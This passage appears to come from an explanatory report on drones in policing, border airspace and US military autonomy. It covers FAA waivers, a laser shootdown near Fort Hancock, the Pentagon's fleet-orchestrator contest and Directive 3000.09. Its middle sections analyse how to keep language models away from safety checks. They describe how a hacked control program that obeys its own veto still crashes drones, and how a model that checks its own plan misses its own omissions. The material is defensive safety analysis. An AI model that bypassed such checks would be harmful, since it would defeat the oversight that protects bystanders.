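Many police forces run drones from real-time crime centres, where staff watch several kinds of feed. The Marshall Project (2023) reported that some centres can draw on feeds from police body cameras and the doorbell cameras of residents who sign up. In a letter supporting Chula Vista in the lawsuit, the Los Angeles County Police Chiefs Association wrote that police could combine drone data with data from licence-plate readers and use facial recognition on it. The letter doesn't establish that Chula Vista does this.

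Suppose a drone films a grey hatchback leaving a street at night, from too far away to read the plate. If 1 per cent of the city's 100,000 cars look like that, the video fits 1,000 of them. Plate readers on nearby roads logged 400 cars in the next five minutes, and about four of those would match by chance. Police now have the plates and registered owners of four cars, and a record of where each car went on other days. If the car they want took a road without a reader, all four owners are innocent.

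An emergency call explains why a person appears in drone video. Footage of a woman pacing on a pavement reveals little by itself, but combined with her brother's call about a psychiatric crisis, it becomes something like a medical record that includes her face and address. Government Technology found that 6 per cent of Chula Vista's drone dispatches were for mental health evaluations.

Gunshot sensors, which are microphones that estimate where a bang came from, could send a drone to a street where nobody has called the police. If a resident then calls about the same noise, the operator sees two reports of one event, which may have been a firework. This is the double counting discussed in the Kabul case, on a smaller scale.

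Linking these systems could also weaken the legal distinction the appeal court drew. In an earlier case, California's Supreme Court had held that plate scans weren't records of investigations, because the readers collect every passing plate and most are irrelevant to any crime. Los Angeles police estimated that they recorded 1.2 million cars a week. The appeal court treated drone video differently because an officer had chosen to send each drone to a particular call. If software launched drones at every sensor alert and read every plate on the way, an officer's choice would play a much smaller part in what was recorded.

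Some police forces have ruled out parts of this in advance. Montgomery County states that its drones don't use facial recognition or record sound.

### Privacy as a reason to film less and disclose less

Police in Chula Vista argue that drones help a short-staffed department and spare people unnecessary encounters with officers. Acting Chief Dan Peak told the Union-Tribune that the drones had prevented many potential shootings. Molina recalled residents calling to ask why a drone had been over their yard. He answered that the drone might have passed over the house while its camera was pointed at a robbery at the mall.

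The appeal court was more concerned, reasoning that a drone that records on its way to a call will sometimes film pool parties and people sunbathing in their backyards. The department now points cameras at the horizon on the return flight, and its spokesman, Manny Salazar, said that operators may point them down only above the scene. That helps, but a level camera still films some of the ground. If the picture extends 20 degrees below the horizontal, a drone at 250 feet can film the ground beyond about 690 feet. At that shallow angle, a fence hides much of the yard behind it, but balconies are still visible.

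Chula Vista adopted many of the privacy rules that the American Civil Liberties Union recommended in 2013, including limits on access to video and a ban on weapons. Civil-liberties groups worry that such limits will loosen over time. They can point to the start of the pandemic, when the city used its drones to broadcast public health announcements to homeless encampments. This use may have been sensible, but it wasn't a response to an emergency call.

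Privacy was also the city's argument for keeping the video secret. Residents who object to a camera over their yard don't want a newspaper to have the footage either, and the court accepted that disclosure raised serious privacy concerns. Castañares, who said he had never opposed police drones as such, wanted to check whether police followed the rules. An independent auditor could do that without publishing footage of anyone's backyard, by watching video from a random sample of flights, including those with a case number. If one flight in 50 broke the camera rule, a sample of 100 would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one violation.

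### One pilot for several drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how such fleets fly. eCFR's *Part 107*, the official online text of the rules for small civil drones, requires the pilot or an observer to keep the aircraft in sight and allows each person only one aircraft at a time. The FAA kept the one-aircraft limit in 2016 because crew duties demand so much concentration, according to extracts reproduced by Rupprecht Law. The FAA can waive both rules for an operator who shows that the flights would be safe.

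Waivers to fly drones out of the pilot's sight have become routine. The Chula Vista police received the first waiver for an urban police force in 2019, allowing flights of up to three miles. According to Unmanned Aerial Online's *What a Drone-as-First-Responder Waiver Requires, Section by Section* (2026), a faster waiver process now has two tiers. One covers "shielded" flights at or below 200 feet, close to buildings or other obstacles where crewed aircraft are unlikely to be. The other allows flights up to 400 feet for drones with equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft.

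The faster process is still based on one pilot per drone. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that 14 public agencies held waivers allowing one pilot to fly several drones as of March 2026, and that the FAA judges each request for such a waiver individually. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA has already approved flying several drones per pilot for some delivery and farm drones. In the same article, an FAA official complained that police often ask for waivers that reduce the danger to officers by shifting it to bystanders.

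These waivers cover small numbers of drones. The manufacturer Skydio claims in its announcement *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* that its software lets one pilot safely operate up to four drones. Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* describes a private security company's waiver for six.

Chula Vista's records help to show why police want this. In March 2021 the city had about 370 drone responses, averaging 15 minutes of video each. If one pilot was on duty for 12 hours a day and flew one drone at a time, that pilot would have been flying for about a quarter of the shift, and roughly one call in four would have arrived during a flight.

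The extra work a second drone creates for the pilot depends on its purpose. In 2020, Chula Vista received approval to fly two drones close together at one incident, so that one could take over from the other without a gap in the video. Both cameras show the same scene, and the pilot has one set of facts to remember. With two drones at separate emergencies, the pilot must follow two scenes and answer questions from two groups of officers. Either drone can need attention while the pilot is busy with the other, as the OFFSET commanders found with far more vehicles. A waiver that specifies only the number of aircraft doesn't distinguish between these uses.

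The FAA wants to replace much of this case-by-case permission with new rules, Part 108, for flights out of the pilot's sight. The August 2025 proposal covers low-altitude flights for deliveries, farming, inspection and public safety, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FAA missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that a presidential order had set for the final version. The main dispute, according to another DroneXL (2026) article, is whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way when they meet at low altitude.

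The FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July without making it public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on 3 December, shortly before a new deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until it takes effect, a police pilot who wants to fly several drones at once needs a waiver.

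### The laser near Fort Hancock

On 26 February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, about 50 miles from El Paso. Lawmakers quoted by Funk and Toropin (2026) of the Associated Press said the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and congressional aides told Reuters the same.

According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP confirmed in a joint statement that the military had fired on a "seemingly threatening" drone in "military airspace", far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. The shootdown is therefore certain. The claim about who owned the drone comes from members of Congress and their aides, but two news agencies reported it separately.

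Two weeks earlier, CBP had itself fired an anti-drone laser near Fort Bliss and hit nothing, and the FAA had temporarily restricted the airspace around El Paso, according to CFJC Today's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). CBP and the military therefore knew that lasers were in use in the area and that the FAA was worried about them.

| Agency | What it did on 26 February | What the public accounts leave open |
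|---|---|---|
| US military | Judged the drone threatening and fired | What it checked first, and whether it asked CBP |
| CBP | Flew the drone, according to lawmakers | Whether it had told the military about the flight |
| FAA | Closed more airspace around Fort Hancock afterwards | Whether it knew about the laser before the military fired |

Control of the airspace was also divided. According to the joint statement, the drone was in military airspace, which suggests that the military had some say over who flew there. The FAA could close the surrounding area to other aircraft, and the military must formally notify the FAA of any counter-drone action inside the United States. That notice might not reach the CBP crew flying a drone.

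The obvious remedy is a shared list of government flights, but crews can still make the same mistake if they treat every unlisted drone as hostile. Suppose CBP makes 20 flights a day in an area and enters 99 per cent of them correctly. On average, one flight every five days would be missing from the list, giving a laser crew about 73 chances a year to shoot down a friendly drone. The crew also needs somebody at the other agency who can answer a call within seconds.

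The military has kept using the laser weapon. In September 2026, it disabled three drones along the Texas border, according to Texas Public Radio's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026).

### A memo about delay

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to get counter-drone systems to troops faster. Under the memo, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, lawyers should review a new weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed. If one agency has cleared a system or a test result, others facing the same threat must use that work. Officials who turn down a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone coordinating body.

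The Pentagon said that the memo didn't change the rules on when troops may use such systems. The memo deals mainly with approval before a weapon reaches a unit, but the unit at Fort Hancock already had a working laser. Its crew didn't know whose drone it was, and a faster legal review would not have helped them find out.

The memo could still affect how carefully people think about such mistakes. Commanders have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable when an unknown drone is circling a base. But the signed explanation is for refusals, and ExecutiveGov mentions no equivalent for approvals. An official who is unsure whether a laser might hit another agency's drone therefore has more paperwork to do if they refuse. However, under the memo, a new system doesn't count as a success until operators have the training, policies and permissions to use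 it lawfully and safely. If the Pentagon takes that seriously, the training should cover how to reach CBP.

Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, it removed references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a review before fielding. Completed legal reviews now go through the task force's legal adviser. Delayed or denied requests are still recorded as a "risk of inaction". Vincent's account mentions no change to how crews identify drones.

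A day before it published Vincent's article, DefenseScoop reported that federal agencies had signed an agreement to counter unauthorised drones without compromising civilian safety. To prevent another incident like the one at Fort Hancock, such an agreement would have to specify whom a crew must ask before firing, how quickly an answer must come, and what the crew should do if none comes.

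## The Pentagon's contests for software that commands a mixed fleet

The US armed forces also have trouble coordinating their own machines. They are buying drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats that were not designed to work together, and they want one operator to direct a mixed group of them in ordinary English. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest worth up to $100 million for software that would make this possible. In November it announced progress but did not name a winner.

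### One contest with several names

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, announced the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge on 13 January (DIU, 2026). It runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. An orchestrator here is software that sits between a commander and the vehicles. It turns the commander's intent, given by speech, text or touch, into tasks for machines of any make.

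The drone-swarm prize that the press reported that month is the same contest. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives the same organiser and sum. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) says that DIU announced it on a Tuesday, and 13 January was a Tuesday. In a separate, earlier effort, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Picks Anduril, L3 for Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2024), DIU chose three companies from a pool of 132 to write software for swarms of thousands of drones under Replicator, a programme to produce cheap drones quickly.

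DIU admitted companies only before the first of several "sprints", rounds that tackle increasingly hard parts of the problem. A company that fails a round is eliminated, and those that perform well can go straight to follow-on contracts. Evaluators test the entries live and consider whether they reduce the operator's workload and work with a range of vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. NextGenDefense adds that the software must fuse data from the whole fleet.

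These are sensible criteria, but DIU's launch notice gives no pass mark and no limit on how often the software may misunderstand an order. Workload is also an ambiguous measure, because it falls both when software does a job well and when an operator stops checking the software's work. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the time, said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. However, the notice doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval, so a winning system could put its operator in the loop for some actions and on the loop for others.

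Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's announcement of 19 November. It names no entrants and gives no scores, and the Pentagon will publish results when the contest ends. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* had described a six-month competition, so the contest has apparently run well over schedule. The announcement shows that evaluators have been testing software, but not that any combat unit uses it.

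Pentagon officials make that distinction. Max Strasiser, who spoke for the orchestrator in November, helps lead Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created on 30 September. The project is to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, Strasiser and his colleague Owen West promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Commanders must be able to use them in combat. The letter gave no start date for operational testing.

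### OpenAI, Google and SpaceX

Neither DIU's launch notice nor the November announcement names a competitor, so outsiders have to rely on press reports. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have any authority over targets.

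Google got through the selection but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg had seen records that referred to the review, so this is better supported than the OpenAI report. TechRadar reported that SpaceX and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, had joined the contest. No public score supports its headline, which put SpaceX in "pole position".

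If Bloomberg's sources described OpenAI's role accurately, it is narrow but still affects safety. A translator that omits half of an order can send a drone to the wrong place, even if it doesn't choose targets.

In the same month, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly disputed what the Pentagon may do with a company's model after buying access to it. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary for defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier could not dictate how the military operates.

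Neither side gave way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Both sides disclaimed the same uses but disagreed about who should enforce the limit. A ban in a contract lets the supplier object if the Pentagon changes its mind, whereas under the Pentagon's terms the only limits are the law and the military's own rules. Either approach would be hard to apply to an orchestrator, because software that only turns speech into tasks is not a weapon but becomes part of one if the drones that receive the tasks select and attack targets by themselves.

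### "Watch the bridge and stay clear of the school"

Suppose a commander gives this nine-word order to an operator with two quadcopters and a ground robot, all unarmed. Software has to settle many questions before any of the machines move. The steps below simplify what such a system has to do.

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text. A language model then splits the text into a task (watch the bridge) and a constraint (stay clear of the school). "Watch" could mean constant video or a look every ten minutes, and "clear" could mean 50 metres or 500. The constraint may apply to the drone, to the ground robot on the road past the school gate, or to where a camera points. The model can either prompt the operator to clarify or fill each gap with a default that the commander didn't choose.

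Next, the software matches the words to objects on a map. It links "the bridge" to a particular structure with coordinates, and "the school" to a building outline. It can then turn the constraint into a shape, such as a circle 200 metres in radius around the school that no vehicle may enter until the mission ends.

The software then allocates the task, giving quadcopter 1 the first watch, holding quadcopter 2 as its relief, and leaving the ground robot where it is because the only road it can take passes the school. Finally, a planner turns the task into waypoints, speeds and camera angles, which the drone's autopilot turns into motor commands.

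The route can be wrong even when the software has parsed the command correctly. Suppose the launch site is 500 metres east of the school and the bridge is 400 metres west of it. Both points are well outside the circle, so a program that checks only waypoints accepts them, and the drone flies straight over the school. A program that checks the whole line between them would reject the route. The shortest detour that stays outside the circle is about 990 metres, compared with 900 for the direct route, which adds nine seconds at 10 metres per second.

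The operator sees a confirmation screen before take-off, as in the prototype by Merritt and colleagues. How much this helps depends on the error and on how the screen presents the plan.

| Error | What the operator sees on a map | Likely to catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software hears "ridge" instead of "bridge" | A drone circling a hill | Yes |
| It picks the wrong one of two bridges | A drone circling a bridge | Only if the operator knows which one the commander meant |
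| It reads "clear" as 50 metres | A small circle round the school | Perhaps, if the screen prints the distance |
| It leaves out the school | A sensible route and no circle | Perhaps not, because nothing on the screen looks wrong |
| The map labels a building that the school left last year | A circle round the old building | No, unless the operator knows the area |
| The route crosses the circle between waypoints | A line through the circle | Yes, but not from a list of waypoints |
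| Quadcopter 2 takes over later without the school constraint | Nothing, because the change comes after approval | No |

The omitted constraint is a good reason to keep the commander's words on the screen. If the software highlighted each phrase that had produced a task or a limit, the commander could see that "stay clear of the school" was not highlighted. A summary written by the same language model is less useful, because a model that left the school out of its plan may well leave it out of the summary.

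An outdated map label is harder to catch because the operator's screen and the planner use the same map and so share the error. Somebody has to compare the map with another source, such as a recent list of schools from the local authority. The relief drone's error is easier to fix, by attaching the school constraint to the whole mission so that it applies to every vehicle.

### Keeping the language model away from the checks

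Grosvenor and colleagues, who built the GURU software, argue against an orchestrator using a language model to check whether its own plan obeys the order. A model can be wrong with high confidence in conditions its training didn't cover, and a second model with similar training is likely to have the same weaknesses.

In an invented example, a model mishandles a constraint in 20 out of 1,000 orders. A separate check that catches 90 per cent of these errors lets two through. If the model checks its own work and catches only 30 per cent because the check shares its blind spots, 14 get through, even though every order is still marked "checked".

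Software can also use ordinary geometry instead of a language model to check whether a route enters a circle. The calculation gives the same answer every time, engineers can test it thoroughly, and clever wording in an order can't create an exception.

GURU has three layers of software agents, each a program with one narrow job. Planning agents forecast and set longer-term plans, action agents turn those plans into bounded decisions, and navigation agents carry out those decisions and monitor the results. Information flows back up, so the planning agents revise a plan when events differ from the forecast. Language models translate a person's intent into a structured internal language and help people review evidence, but they make no consequential decisions.

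A rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before the action takes effect. It works on records that give each quantity a type and a unit, which prevents it from treating 200 feet as 200 metres. It blocks any action that violates a limit, however well the plan scores otherwise. A trusted method then confirms the result. For aircraft, this might be an established algorithm for detecting and avoiding other traffic. A person sets the goals and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system.

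The arrangement extends an older engineering idea called Simplex, in which a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified one approaches a safety limit. Its weakness is that a fixed rule can be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw. A drone forbidden to enter the circle can't look for survivors if the school catches fire, so somebody needs the authority to lift the rule, and the system should record who did.

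A rules engine can also enforce only the rules it receives. If the language model leaves out the school, the geometry program has no circle to check and will accept a route over the playground. The system therefore needs a second source for such limits. Staff could load schools and hospitals as no-fly areas before the mission, and the rules engine would apply them even if the language model left them out.

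### What GURU shows about 200 aircraft

GURU uses simulated teams of 200 aircraft under human supervision to test whether the same division of roles works for a moving fleet as well as for engineering software. But Grosvenor and colleagues rank their measured evidence from two other fields, simulating airflow and tracking objects in space, as their best.

In the airflow work, 74 of 100 simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes reached a stable answer with GURU's workflow, each in a single attempt. Fewer than 1 per cent did so without it. Removing the rules layer lowered the simulations' score for capturing the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface by 13 percentage points. In a test on visualisation software, better retrieval of documentation and specialised model components raised the success rate from 55 to 75 per cent. For judging the risk of collisions in orbit, a learned model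 combined with trusted physics scored highest of five methods, which included fully retrained language models.

These results support the claim that hard checks needn't make a system less capable, but they are weak evidence about drones in combat. A failed airflow simulation can be run again, and it doesn't face jamming or changes on the ground, such as a school moving to a new site. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GURU, say that their applications vary in maturity and that they don't offer them as demonstrations fit for certification.

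Human approval would also be a bottleneck. At the alert rate in the earlier queueing example, 200 aircraft would give one operator 100 seconds of work every minute. A supervisor could approve whole plans instead, but would then rely on the rules engine for everything in them.

### A guard between the software and the motors

An enemy may break into the computer that runs a rules engine. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) tested a further safeguard, a safety board on each vehicle that can veto a command at the last moment. In the full design, the board is made of analogue circuits, which contain no software to hack. For these tests, the researchers simulated it in a digital twin, a computer model of the real vehicles. The twin ran PX4, an open-source autopilot, with the same low-level code that flies real drones. ROS 2, a widely used robotics toolkit,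 carried messages between the programs.

In the scenario, two drones and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast 400 metres square, and a small intruder flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. The software treats it as a candidate target only if radar and a radio detector both pick it up within three seconds of each other. A camera on one of the drones must then confirm it, again within three seconds, and a supervisor must authorise a response to that particular target. The nearest drone then intercepts the intruder, and the ground vehicle observes it.

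All 20 ordinary runs produced a mission, on average 12.2 seconds after the first detection. Almost all of that time was spent waiting for the intruder to come within range of the sensors, because the supervisor was a script that approved at once. The researchers then ran 60 trials in which the software should refuse, and it never launched a mission. Twenty of these trials had conflicting sensor reports, 20 had an outdated camera confirmation and 20 had a supervisor who said no.

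Twenty clean runs leave a lot of room for rare failures. When a test has produced no failures in n runs, the method used in the paper gives this upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

For 20 runs that is 16 per cent. Bringing it below 1 per cent would take about 380 clean runs of each kind.

The confirmed threat also expires after about 18.5 seconds. When the script waited five or ten seconds before approving, every mission went ahead, but when it waited 20 seconds, none did. The time limit prevents the drones from acting on old evidence, but it also gives the supervisor a deadline. For the operator with 100 drones in the queueing example, about 73 per cent of approvals would come too late.

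The camera's direction was another limit. Radar and radio picked up intruders that came from behind or from far to the east, but the camera pointed elsewhere. The software therefore followed its rules correctly in launching no mission in any of those 40 runs, and the intruders got through.

The researchers also sabotaged the system on purpose, with ten runs for each arrangement.

| Fault | Arrangement | Result |
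|---|---|---|
| A forged mission sends a drone towards a building | The safety board vetoes, with or without a separate gate | No collisions |
| A hacked control program steers a drone at a building | The hacked program is responsible for obeying the veto | Ten collisions at almost 5 metres per second |
| The same hacked program | A separate gate blocks vetoed commands | No collisions; the drone stops about 6 metres away |
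| Fake sensor reports describe an intruder that doesn't exist | The supervisor approves | Ten missions against nothing |
| The same fake reports | The supervisor refuses | No missions |
| The safety board's clock is stuck at zero | The board vetoes everything | The vehicle stays grounded in all ten runs |

The paper's most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which differ only in the gate. The board detected the danger in both cases, but in the second row the hacked program was supposed to apply the veto to itself, and an average of 18 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot. An orchestrator that lets a language model decide whether to accept a rejection would have the same flaw.

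The veto distance also has to allow for braking. The board's default was to veto when an object came within 1.5 metres, but a drone flying at 5 metres per second travels about 4 metres before it stops. The researchers therefore set the drones' limit at 10 metres.

In an early version of the twin, two drones had an unplanned collision. Each time the sensors reconfirmed the intruder, the software issued what looked like a new mission and assigned it to the nearest drone, so both drones ended up chasing the same target. Their proximity sensors covered only the area straight ahead, but the drones approached each other from above, below and the side. After the impact, the tilt guard gave an order to hold position, which can't right a drone that has turned over. The researchers fixed the software so that it assigned each target only once.

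The simulated board ran on the same computer as the software it was guarding against, so an attacker who controlled that computer would have controlled both. Surviving such an attack is the main reason for having a separate board, and Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge that only a test on separate hardware can show whether it would. They generated the sensor reports from the simulator's known positions, so the results don't measure how often a real camera would confuse a gull with a drone. No human supervisor took part, and the chain ran with only three vehicles.

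### Permitted commands with the wrong purpose

The safety board reads distance, tilt, battery level and altitude. It has no map and no information about what the commander asked for. It stopped the forged mission because a building stood in the way. Had the forged order sent the drone to hover in open air 40 metres above a playground, every reading would have been normal and the board would have let the command through.

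Adding the school to a no-fly map would fix that problem. But a drone could still watch the wrong bridge from a legal position, or point its camera at the playground from 201 metres away. A drone in the right place might also stream its video to someone who shouldn't have it. None of these commands is physically unsafe, so a guard that blocks only unsafe movement would allow them. It would also allow an armed drone to fly a steady, collision-free course towards a bus that somebody had wrongly labelled as a troop carrier.

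The board also can't detect faults in the information it uses. In a bench test, the researchers froze its clock at a plausible time and stopped the sensors from updating. The board could no longer detect that the last readings were out of date, and it kept using them in all ten runs. It still reacted if a new reading showed an obstacle. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the board its own clock that no attacker can reach.

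To identify an error of purpose, an investigator has to compare the drone's actions with the original order. The twin keeps some of the necessary records, because each vehicle's task can be traced back to the supervisor's authorisation and the sensor reports. For the bridge mission, an audit log would also need to include the commander's exact words, the version of the map, the radius that the software used for "clear" and any constraint that it discarded. The investigator could then tell whether the drone flew over the school because the commander forgot to mention it, the model left it out, or the map showed it in the wrong street.

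## What US Directive 3000.09 requires of people who command autonomous drones

When the Pentagon opened its contest for fleet software, it didn't specify which actions a person would have to approve. Its general policy on that question is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. The directive applies to weapons that use lethal or non-lethal force with some degree of autonomy, from their design to their use in combat. It binds only the Pentagon and the armed forces, so it doesn't cover police departments or the border agency.

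US policy does not ban weapons that select their own targets, as the Congressional Research Service points out in its *Defense Primer* (2026), though news reports have sometimes described the directive as such a ban. The directive also does not require a person to approve every attack.

### Judgment instead of approval

The directive's main rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". The right level can vary with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within one weapon, according to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Judgment, which is different from manual control, covers how, when, where and why people use a weapon. A commander can therefore exercise it before launch by deciding where drones may search, for how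 long and for which targets, and may never see the target that is attacked.

The wording is flexible for a practical reason, since nobody would have time to approve 30 shots if 30 missiles were heading for a base. But because the text sets no minimum, outsiders can rarely show that a commander broke the rule. In 2016, US diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 critique in Just Security.

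The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop is called "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous.

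These categories only roughly match the usual terms "human in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must select the target, but software may decide when to fire. One selection can also cover several attacks.

### Three fleets

| Fleet | What a person decides | Category | Senior review before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drones that search | Where to look | Outside the directive | No |
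| Armed drones that attack what an operator selected | Each target, or one specific group | Semi-autonomous | No, if the drones have no autonomous mode |
| Armed drones that select targets within an area | The area, the time and the kinds of target | Autonomous | Yes, apart from some defensive and non-lethal uses |

The four river drones belong in the first row because the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A military surveillance fleet would belong there too, however much of the flying and searching its software did. This exclusion makes sense for a weapons policy, but a surveillance drone can still contribute to a wrong attack. If its software labels a farm truck as a rocket launcher on a shared map, an operator elsewhere may select the truck and hit it with a semi-autonomous weapon that works as designed. The directive requires weapons to use data sources that the relevant staff can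 audit, but it doesn't explain how far back along the chain of sensors that duty reaches.

Pasika's drones, which circle until their operator picks a target, would fit the second row if the US armed forces used them. Software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets and guide the weapon, as long as the operator makes the selection. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank doesn't. An operator could therefore select a formation of six tanks once and send six drones, which could divide the tanks among themselves by auction, and nobody would have to approve each attack separately.

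A Swedish test comes closest to the third row, although it involved only one drone. The start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the software for an attack drone from BAE Systems Bofors. The drone located possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone spent about 200 seconds on reconnaissance and finished the mission in under 320. The test took place in January 2026 but drew wide press coverage only in September.

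People set the mission's limits and target priorities, and someone pressed a button to start it. No operator directly commanded the strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ* ("NATO drones will get around jamming"). Tom's Hardware reports that a pilot stood by as a failsafe, but the drone completed the mission without needing a radio link. The full headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, also mentions a human-drawn map, but the public accounts don't establish who drew it or how large an area it covered.

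Under the US definitions, this drone was an autonomous weapon because it selected its own target. Tom's Hardware describes the limits people set as directing the drone to engage an armoured engineering vehicle, but an instruction to prefer a type of vehicle leaves the selection to the drone. People would have made the selection only if they had picked out that particular vehicle. The weapon was also operator-supervised, because the pilot could intervene.

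The test is good evidence that a small onboard computer can run the whole sequence, but weak evidence about safety, because it was a developer's demonstration and the accounts give no error rate. It also doesn't show how well people can supervise a fleet of such drones. After the reconnaissance, the pilot had less than 120 seconds to stop the attack. If 12 drones finished searching together and each target took ten seconds to check, one operator would need 120 seconds to check them all. With 20 drones, at least eight would attack unchecked. The directive defines operator supervision as the ability to stop a weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a drone that meets this definition when flown alone could fail to meet it in a large fleet.

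The directive also leaves unclear what counts as the weapon in a fleet, since its glossary defines neither a fleet nor a swarm. In a trio like Swarmer's, the scout carries no bombs, so on its own it would be outside the directive. If the scout's software selected a trench and the bombers attacked it without an operator's choice, the three drones together would have selected and engaged a target, although no single drone did both. It therefore makes sense to review the trio as one weapon system. Just Security predicts that this problem will grow as autonomy shifts from individual weapons to networks of connected machines.

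### Six signatures and some exceptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and comes with a test plan. In the second, they need demonstrated results and a completed legal review. If the algorithms, mission, setting or kinds of target later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

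Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this process if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones are also exempt, as long as they attack only objects, not people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers only defense against a sudden or massed attack. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include a jammer, are exempt too. All of these weapons still go through the ordinary approval process.

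The service or command developing a weapon submits it for senior review, and may ask a working group whether a review is necessary. A drone that its sponsor wrongly classes as semi-autonomous might therefore never reach the senior officials. Anduril's Altius drones, described in Just Security, can reportedly carry out a whole attack, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision. A change of settings or procedure can move such a weapon between the semi-autonomous and autonomous categories.

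The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Congressional Research Service reports that a law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The testing rules apply whether or not a weapon needs senior review. Testers must work in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, they must confirm that critical safety features still work, and any new operating state may need separate tests.

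This is a very large task for a swarm. If each of eight drones can be searching, tracking, attacking, returning or out of contact, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. If the drones are interchangeable, only the number in each state matters, and 495 combinations remain. In the earlier calculation for the coastal-defence simulation, showing a failure rate below 1 per cent took about 380 runs without a failure, so showing the same for each of the 495 combinations would take about 188,000. Only simulation could supply that many runs, and a simulator can reproduce only the unexpected events its designers thought to include. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and for reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels, but it leaves officials to set the numbers.

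### What falls to commanders and operators

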